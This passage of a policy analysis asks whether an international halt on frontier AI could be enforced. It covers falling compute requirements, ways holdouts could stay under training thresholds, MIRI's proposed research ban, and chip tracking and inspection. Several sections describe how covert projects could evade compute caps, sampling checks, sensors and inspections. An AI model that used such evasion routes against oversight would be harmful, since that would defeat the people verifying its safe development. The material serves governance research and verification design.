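|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models and public methods, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 13.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
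| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 5.7 (15 to 1.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, many benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 3.5 (never to 1.6) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.7 (9 to 1.6) |
| Scher | Catch-up, all training | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.1 (9 to 1.2) |

None of these studies observed the conditions that a halt would create. Every study of real models measured progress in methods while the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so gains that appear only at larger scale would look like a steady stream of new ideas. From this, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller if compute had stopped growing. A halt would stop that growth for everyone who complies and for any holdout without a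 large supply of chips.

Even without restrictions on research, a halt would also slow progress because leading developers would no longer release better models for others to learn from, and there would be fewer large experiments to show which ideas work. The compute needed for a dangerous system might then fall much more slowly than it has in recent years.

The rate of decline might also rise, because AI systems can already do some AI research. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find better training data largely by trial and error. Ho thinks a compute shortage would probably limit this process but still gives roughly a 15 percent chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of progress in one year. A system that once needed 10²⁶ operations would then need 10²¹, which a good gaming computer could perform in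 less than a year.

Another limitation is that the studies measure how fast the compute needed to pass a test falls when some model has already passed it. Nobody has trained a system that could defeat human resistance, so nobody knows whether the compute needed for one would fall at the same rate.

If the leading powers stopped before anyone built a dangerous system, it seems fair to guess that the compute needed for one would fall by a factor of 2 or 3 each year, reaching the sixteen H100s in six to nine years. If they stopped afterwards, it would be more prudent to assume that this would take two or three years. Both guesses assume that people still do most of the research.

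### What cheaper training does to the leaders' advantage

Falling costs help everyone, including the developers who already lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. A large developer therefore moves on to new capabilities while smaller developers reach the ones it already had.

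Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁷ operations and a holdout with 2 × 10²³, and both have the same methods. The leader has 5,000 times as much compute and will always have the better model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the holdout reaches each capability 7.8 years after the leader. If it falls by a factor of 10, the delay is 3.7 years. Faster progress doesn't change the leader's compute advantage, but it gives defenders less time to prepare for each new danger.

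The performance effect protects people when the leaders use their better models for defence and the defence works. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software security, where a strong model could find and fix flaws before weaker models exploit them. Defence looks harder in biology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed. Protection also weakens if performance reaches a ceiling, because followers catch up once extra compute brings the leaders little benefit. The leaders can still run many more copies of their models, however.

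Byrnes doubts that a system's danger should be measured by its strength relative to other systems. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that arranging a pandemic takes a certain absolute level of skill, even if better systems exist elsewhere. Byrnes adds that the owners of those better systems might fail to use them for protection, much as powerful institutions full of clever people have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

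A halt would cap the performance of AI systems built by everyone who obeys it, while the access effect would keep helping holdouts. Members would still have far more chips than holdouts and could run many copies of existing models, which would help against holdouts who had not yet passed the cap.

### Is there a floor?

If even the minimum compute needed for a dangerous capability were more than small groups could afford, the decline would stop before they could reach it. The human brain is the main evidence about where that minimum lies.

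Byrnes starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, which estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that reproducing each one takes 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Byrnes thinks the low end is closer to the truth, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could implement it directly instead of imitating each cell. On this view, 10¹⁴ operations per second is more than enough. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a chip for gaming computers, performs about 8 × 10¹³. In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with this chip could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

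The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second five years after its first demonstration, several thousand times Byrnes's figure. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and that graphics chips handle such circuits very differently from the way neurons do. If so, a chip's advertised speed overstates how much brain-like work it can do.

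All these figures are for running a system, whereas a compute threshold applies to training one. A person learns for about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds, before reaching full professional ability. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is 10²³ operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in about six months. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the total is 10²⁶. The calculation ignores whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which programmers would have to rediscover. Even so, it gives little reason to expect the minimum training compute to be high enough for a threshold to help. If someone discovered a learning method as efficient as the brain's, an unmonitored cluster might already be large enough to use it.

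Byrnes predicts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a new kind of AI will need very little compute to train and will not depend on huge collections of human text. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he connects this with an older scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. The decay formula would not predict such an event. The compute needed would barely change for years and then drop by several orders of magnitude at once, and a threshold designed for language models would fail without warning.

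No past change in language models has produced a sudden 500-fold drop in the compute needed that also worked on small computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and by much less in small experiments. Byrnes can reply that language models are the wrong comparison and that the brain proves efficient learning is possible. That is true, but it does not tell us whether people will discover the method in ten years or a hundred. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if people eventually got general intelligence running on a home computer from 1995, but he guessed that coming close to that limit might take a century or a millennium.

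### Ways round a training threshold

A holdout can also stay below a training threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the ability of a model called BERT with about 3 percent of the compute. Developers normally count only the small model's training run, because somebody else has already trained the large one. With a similar reduction, distilling a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train might take about 3 × 10²³.

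Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another, but the student model seldom surpasses its teacher by this means alone. If nobody has trained a dangerous model, there is nothing dangerous to distil. Each time a more capable model's parameters or outputs become available, the risk grows and a compute threshold offers less protection.

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Ho, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026) compares this to the arrival of the transformer. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. MIRI's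 draft has a separate, lower limit for post-training, but a tenfold gain on top of a permitted model is still equivalent to raising the training limit tenfold.

Some dangerous tools may never need much compute. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, as Pilz and colleagues note, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Sixteen H100s could do that much work in under five hours, and a compute threshold low enough to cover it would also restrict ordinary computing.

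Finally, a holdout can use compute to run a model. A system can try a hard problem thousands of times and keep the best answer, or many copies can divide a project among them. Running a model is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of three. Scher mentions an experiment in which language models produced working attacks on software for about $24 each. A ceiling on training operations does not restrict any of this activity, but a limit on chips does, because a holdout needs the same hardware to run a model as to train one.

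## Can algorithmic research itself be slowed?

In the example above, sixteen H100s became enough for a 10²⁶-operation system after 5.7 years of threefold yearly progress, so a fixed limit on chips eventually fails. Authorities could keep lowering the limit, but in time it would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

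The alternative is to slow the research. Suppose governments cut research effort to a tenth of its present level. If progress is proportional to effort, the yearly improvement factor falls from 3 to about 1.12, and the wait grows from 5.7 years to 57. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing most of them might slow progress less. If progress depends on the square root of effort, the factor falls only to 1.4 and the wait is 18 years. Either delay would matter a great deal to a plan that needs decades.

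Governments could try to get there indirectly, by denying researchers the computing power for experiments, or they could ban the research itself.

### How much compute does a discovery need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models with unusually full documentation. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations used in the original research paper's experiments and noted the capacity of the hardware.

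Many of the computing totals are small. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could repeat those experiments in under two hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of calculating the same result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

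Barnett then asked which of the improvements would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. MIRI's draft allows 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study counts only published experiments. But even if the transformer's inventors ran nine failed experiments of the same size for every one they reported, sixteen H100s could run them all in under a day. A more serious omission is the later work that showed which ideas still work in large models. The compute used to develop a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 would use about a thousand H100s. A cap might slow research more by then, although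 researchers may use that much compute only because they have it.

A group at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a more encouraging result for compute caps, described in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). The group reviewed several families of language models and sorted algorithmic advances by whether they help at every scale or only with a lot of compute. It then tested some of them on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, three advances that help at every scale cut the compute requirement 3.5-fold. Published estimates of the savings from advances that depend on scale, above all the transformer, range from 10-fold to 50-fold. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, made no difference to training the small model but became valuable when models grew so large that memory ran short.

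Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to scale-dependent advances. The team tested only one small model, so the claim about large scales rests on other people's results. It does fit the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent, measured logarithmically, of the gains they could reconstruct.

The transformer is central to both studies. It took little compute to invent and helped most in large models, so a cap would not have prevented its invention but would have kept people from learning how valuable it was. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Someone with sixteen chips might have many promising ideas and no way to tell which would work in large models.

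Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

A cap may also work less well than the historical record suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work on small systems, the methods a holdout with few chips most needs. The XLab team's own preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), concludes that controls on chip exports may slow progress but can't fully prevent it. A cap on compute therefore seems likely to slow the development of large systems moderately, and the discoveries that would help small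 holdouts only slightly.

### MIRI's case for a ban

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include it because they think chip limits would fail without it. One reason is that the compute requirement is steadily falling. They also fear that another invention on the scale of the transformer could come suddenly and might give inspectors no warning, and that other kinds of AI could need too little hardware for chip limits to affect them.

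The draft agreement would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. A treaty body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

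Drawing that line would be hard, especially for data. Better training text accounts for much of the recent progress, and a team that filters web pages for a harmless product may also be improving the training data for a dangerous one. Scher admits that such improvements would be hard to define and detect.

MIRI's team thinks a ban is feasible partly because few people can do the research. The published contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names. Allowing for companies that publish no lists, the team estimates that the top developers have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the subject. The team estimates that "thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the relevant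 skills.

These lists include only people who do the work today, mostly at companies with enormous budgets, and leave out others who could learn it. The small numbers are good evidence that a ban could break up the large teams behind steady progress, but weaker evidence that it could prevent someone outside those teams from having a surprising idea.

A ban could slow research without catching everyone, because most scientists want legal and respectable jobs and investors avoid criminal enterprises. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The size of the drop depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the law.

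### How inspectors would check

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who have done restricted research or work in nearby fields, and the researcher's home government could observe. Inspectors would track where these people are employed and place auditors in organisations whose legal work resembles prohibited research.

The draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher suggests adding rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government with something to hide might try to identify informants or block their messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that every employee should spend the same length of time with inspectors, so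 that a long meeting doesn't reveal who is informing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, much sooner than most technical methods would be ready.

Inspectors would also examine training runs. Anyone training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to use approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be evidence of illegal research. AI could do much of the code review and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspections would also make secret discoveries less useful, because a covert team could not use them on the world's large, monitored clusters without revealing them. They would not cover training on hidden chips.

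Of the 28 mechanisms Scher catalogues, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look the most promising against secret projects. They work best when many people know the secret. In a programme with five hundred engineers, any of the engineers could inform, as could their recruiters, suppliers and families, but a group of four friends with a few chips has almost no potential informants. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, a size that was enough for about half of the innovations Barnett examined. Scher and colleagues also accept that inspectors might miss small groups working on unconventional kinds of AI.

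### The nuclear precedent

The United States has restricted a whole field of knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government documents. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for their research ban, along with a 1951 law that lets the government bar inventors from publishing or using their own inventions.

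The courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Secrecy didn't last in cryptography either. The United States classed encryption as a military export until 1996, and strong encryption is now standard on smartphones.

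The nuclear record also includes incentives. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. MIRI's team suggests similar help for AI researchers who lose their jobs.

A ban on AI research would lack two advantages that nuclear secrecy had. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. A better training algorithm reduces the amount of hardware needed, so a leaked idea also weakens the controls on chips. Nuclear secrecy also let each government's own scientists continue their work, whereas a halt would require every government to give up research it might want for itself. The nuclear precedent shows that democracies will accept severe limits on publication, but it offers less reason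 to think they could stop a profitable field from advancing for decades.

### Public research or secret research?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends making research public. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centres, allow training compute to grow and use regulation to limit algorithmic progress.

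The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, proposes making nearly all of the leading developers' code, experiments and algorithms public. Models' parameters and some data would stay secret. Its rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders this way, compared with 14 percent if researchers lived and worked inside sealed facilities. If those percentages apply to progress on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold gain at the legal projects would give a holdout about a 22-fold gain under the open arrangement and a 1.9-fold gain under the sealed one.

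The authors accept this drawback because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Officials would have to judge which algorithms are too dangerous to allow. If the research is secret, almost all the experts who understand it work for the companies those officials regulate. Publication would let academics and competitors find the mistakes. It would also weaken the motive to race, since a company gains little from an invention that its rivals see at once.

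A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, supports this view from experience in a post on Planned Obsolescence. To study the risks at several AI companies, METR had to justify each question in advance and then wait while the companies decided what to redact. If the research were open, outsiders could examine it directly. The staff member acknowledges that companies would then lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

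Critics of the plan replied that publication cannot be undone. One pointed to the transformer, which Google published and OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses on. This critic would limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime. Another participant answered that the US and Chinese governments would both still know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would probably end in disaster too, but defended secrecy as a way to gain time.

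Others would put most of the effort into hardware. One proposal is to let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute, which its proponent thinks would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another is to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Its proponent argues that governments are much better at controlling physical objects than at judging research, and imagines an Indian company whose new training method makes its model subtly smarter. By the time overworked regulators understand the change, competitors have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The same proponent doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. In the example of the sixteen H100s, a twofold slowdown would lengthen the wait from 5.7 years to about 11.

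One Plan A author replied that dismantling the factories might be as good or better, but would make a hidden stock of chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a decisive lead in a world with little other computing power.

Plan A has the reverse problem. If regulators hold algorithms back while data centres multiply, one forbidden discovery could suddenly make all those chips far more powerful. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* attributes this worry to Davidson and others. One of its authors replies that inventions which work with far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. That is true of the past decade, but nearly everyone was working on larger systems then.

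Openness also may not slow research much by itself. Scientists like to publish, so the chance to publish might attract more of them to the field. One of the plan's authors accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, according to a comment by someone from the show.

For stopping holdouts alone, secrecy and tight compute limits look better than publication. The strongest argument for publication is that holdouts are only part of the danger, because an agreement also fails if its own members approve something unsafe. But the publication plan relies on regulators to hold back algorithms year after year, and any mistake would be public immediately. A compute limit is easier to enforce, although it would also become less effective if algorithms kept improving.

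### When AI systems do the research

All these schemes become harder to enforce if research no longer needs many people. AI already does a large share of the work at the leading companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's figures, that AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports that AI generates half of new code at Google.

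Writing code is only part of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and reveal little about choosing which ideas to pursue. People still matter, but a rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months suggests that their share of the work could shrink quickly.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI assumed in their draft that the AI systems of August 2025 could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly need to watch for new training runs. If existing systems can do research, inspectors would also need to watch what people use them for, which the team expects to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

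Automation also undermines the argument that AI researchers are few enough to monitor. Governments might keep track of ten thousand scientists, but anyone with the parameters of a capable model can run as many copies as their chips allow. The copies have no employment records, and a project with few human members has few potential whistleblowers. Scher observes that secret AI research needs both experts and compute today, but would need only compute once AI could do the experts' work.

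Scher would prefer to prevent such systems from being built. An agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. This would have been easier before 2026. Governments would have to keep the parameters of existing models secure, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that countries could agree to train models to refuse to help anyone violate a treaty. That would help with models that stay on their owners' servers, but users of open-weight models can undo this training.

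Automation gives the enforcers some advantages too. AI could screen every request and answer on monitored chips for signs of illegal research, and people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring scientists. But a model can do research on relatively few chips, so Scher thinks this screening would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster.

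A shortage of compute might still hold automated researchers back. A holdout with sixteen H100s would have to divide them between running the AI and testing its ideas, and if the most valuable ideas prove useful only at large scale, even brilliant researchers would get stuck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version in which better algorithms bring no further gains until developers acquire more compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how severe this bottleneck is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if it is mild, rapid software progress would soon make rules based on compute out of date for the leading developers.

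A research ban would therefore work best if it began while discoveries still took large teams of people. Scher already considers secret data centres the hardest verification problem, and as AI does more of the research, enforcement will depend more on whether inspectors can find the chips.

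## What would enforcement by inspection and chip tracking consist of?

Under the agreement MIRI proposed in November 2025, inspectors would count new AI chips at the factories that make them, locate the chips already in use, move them to monitored sites and check what they do there. The plan concentrates on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are hard to copy or hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that computing power is easy to measure and that only a few companies own large amounts of it.

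Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips need a version of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. The finished chips are too expensive for most people to own in quantity, and they use a lot of electricity. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, as much as several thousand homes.

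### Counting new chips

Inspectors would track every AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. They could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and many circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training. A factory whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

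Members could normally sell chips to one another once the treaty body had recorded the sale. Sales of chip-making machines would need approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat these machines more strictly because AI chips usually last only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a government long after it left the agreement. The two countries could also cap the world's yearly chip output to stop anyone from stockpiling chips for a sudden push to build superintelligence.

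They would have this power as the first members of an Executive Council, where each would hold a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and would object to the island signing an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by it, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar arrangement might cover chip factories.

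Controlling new chip production is probably the strongest part of the scheme. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and asked where each measure would stop working as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. They concluded that governments could still control new production if dangerous AI needed far fewer chips, because there are so few factories and suppliers that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Thieves might steal some chips in transit, and small thefts would matter more as the number of chips needed fell.

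### Locating the chips that already exist

Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but they think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, covers only 15 percent of the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

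Each government would do most of the searching on its own territory. It could require owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip and server makers. It could also interview the technicians who build data centres, investigate black markets and pay people to hand over chips. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records and visit suspicious buildings, including aluminium smelters and other plants that use enough electricity to conceal a data centre.

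The timetable depends on how quickly each cluster could do forbidden training. By the proposal's figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days, so authorities should register clusters of that size on the first day. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days, so its deadline is day 10, and a cluster of 100 would need 117 days, so its deadline is day 100. Sixteen chips would need two years, and the proposal allows about that long to find them all. This does not quite fit the proposal's treaty text, which gives members 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

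Most chips would not have to move. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where it is once inspectors had installed cameras and other equipment. Owners of clusters smaller than about 1,000 chips would have to move them to a shared site, but they would still own them and could use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Each government would update its chip register every ninety days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had witnessed its destruction.

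If someone reported a hidden site, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The other country could still use its intelligence services and treat the refusal as evidence of cheating, as governments do in nuclear disputes.

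### Where the limits fall

The table compares the proposed limits with the training compute of known models. The last column shows how long sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take to do the same work.

| Limit or model | Operations | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | 1 week |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 10 weeks |
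| Ban on training new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | more than 10²⁵ | more than 20 years |

These times assume the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision number format. That is about two and a half times the speed assumed in the earlier examples, so a skilled holdout might wait a little less than those examples suggest.

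The ban would cover training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because many have open weights and cannot be recalled, but could not train them much further. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show the code and data to the treaty body in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the treaty body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

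MIRI's ban is the strictest of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It begins at 10²⁴ operations, while one of the others begins at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would make up the difference between 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ in about six years, so MIRI's lower limit provides more time. But it also requires inspectors to keep track of much smaller clusters. The two proposals with the highest limits would begin licensing at about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and clusters of those sizes are considerably easier to find than clusters of seventeen.

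### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors still have to find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into confirming that declared uses are genuine and compliant, making sure that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and making sure that there are no hidden data centres.

Inspectors could confirm a declared use by rerunning part of the calculation and comparing the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how they might do this without learning the operator's secrets. A device on the network cables would copy all the data entering or leaving the chips and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes. Later it would pick some at random, and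 the operator would have to bring the matching data to a sealed, offline computer. That computer would repeat the work and report only the facts both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

Random checks can detect even rare cheating because inspectors need to catch a cheat only once. Suppose an operator falsifies one job in a thousand. If inspectors check 5,000 jobs at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Some honest records would also fail the test because of software bugs or faulty chips. The two governments would need a procedure for telling accidents from violations, which the working draft does not yet contain. Without one, cheats could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

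Sampling can't expose a job that left no record, so inspectors must also account for all of a cluster's time. MIRI's low limit makes this hard. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days, or 0.3 percent of a year. If inspectors can't explain what the cluster was doing for that long, they can't rule out a forbidden run. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the same cluster would have to train for more than three years, and even fairly rough accounts would show whether it had.

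Sensors could help fill gaps in the records, but it is uncertain how well they would work against an operator determined to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy on one set of data-centre records. The software used several measurements, including power and network traffic, because power use alone does not distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. If its errors fell evenly, it would misclassify about fifty of every thousand ordinary jobs, and an operator trying to deceive it would presumably cause more errors. In a more demanding test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 while researchers hid periods of training among periods when the chip was supposed to be serving users.

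Inspectors could also make training impractical on chips that are only supposed to run finished models by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, whereas chips answering questions mostly send text. Over a link of 10 megabytes per second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours at one byte per parameter, while a written answer would take a fraction of a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this idea as especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Slowing connections would work less well if developers found ways to train with fewer or smaller updates.

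Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the weakest point. All the other checks apply to chips that inspectors already know about. They think outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately concealed them, but that the chances drop sharply below that size. Scher and colleagues also call clusters of 10,000 fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, a size still several times MIRI's limit.

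### What is ready now

Governments could start using the simplest methods immediately. Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. They can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites around the world this way, using more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

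Engineers would probably need another year or two to develop devices that can be added to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof case, would take less than two years to design and test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that a concentrated effort might produce some external monitors in several months. One candidate is the network device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which is still a schematic design.

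New security features inside the chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and owners would have to replace the old ones. Each country would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a back door in the design, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed widely about hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic said it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic said it would never work.

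Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The MIRI team believes its agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025. Scher is an author of both works, which reach different conclusions because Harack and colleagues want a system that protects secrets while the chips keep working, whereas MIRI's draft gives inspectors continuous physical access. The draft also has a crude fallback: if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off, and the inspectors check that it stays off.

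That fallback would work but would be expensive. A government that had to choose between closing its data centres and accepting weak evidence would face heavy pressure to accept the evidence. The better monitoring tools would therefore help the agreement last, even though MIRI's technical case does not strictly require them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so much of the technical work on verification concerns clusters far larger than MIRI's limit.

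### What could wear the system down

New manufacturers would make chips harder to track. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips. This would be manageable as long as China belonged to the agreement and let inspectors into its factories, but each additional country with the technology would also need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten say a secret factory for leading chips is not feasible at present because the plants are too large and complex. They expect this to change as dangerous AI needs less hardware, although by then hidden data centres would probably be the bigger problem.

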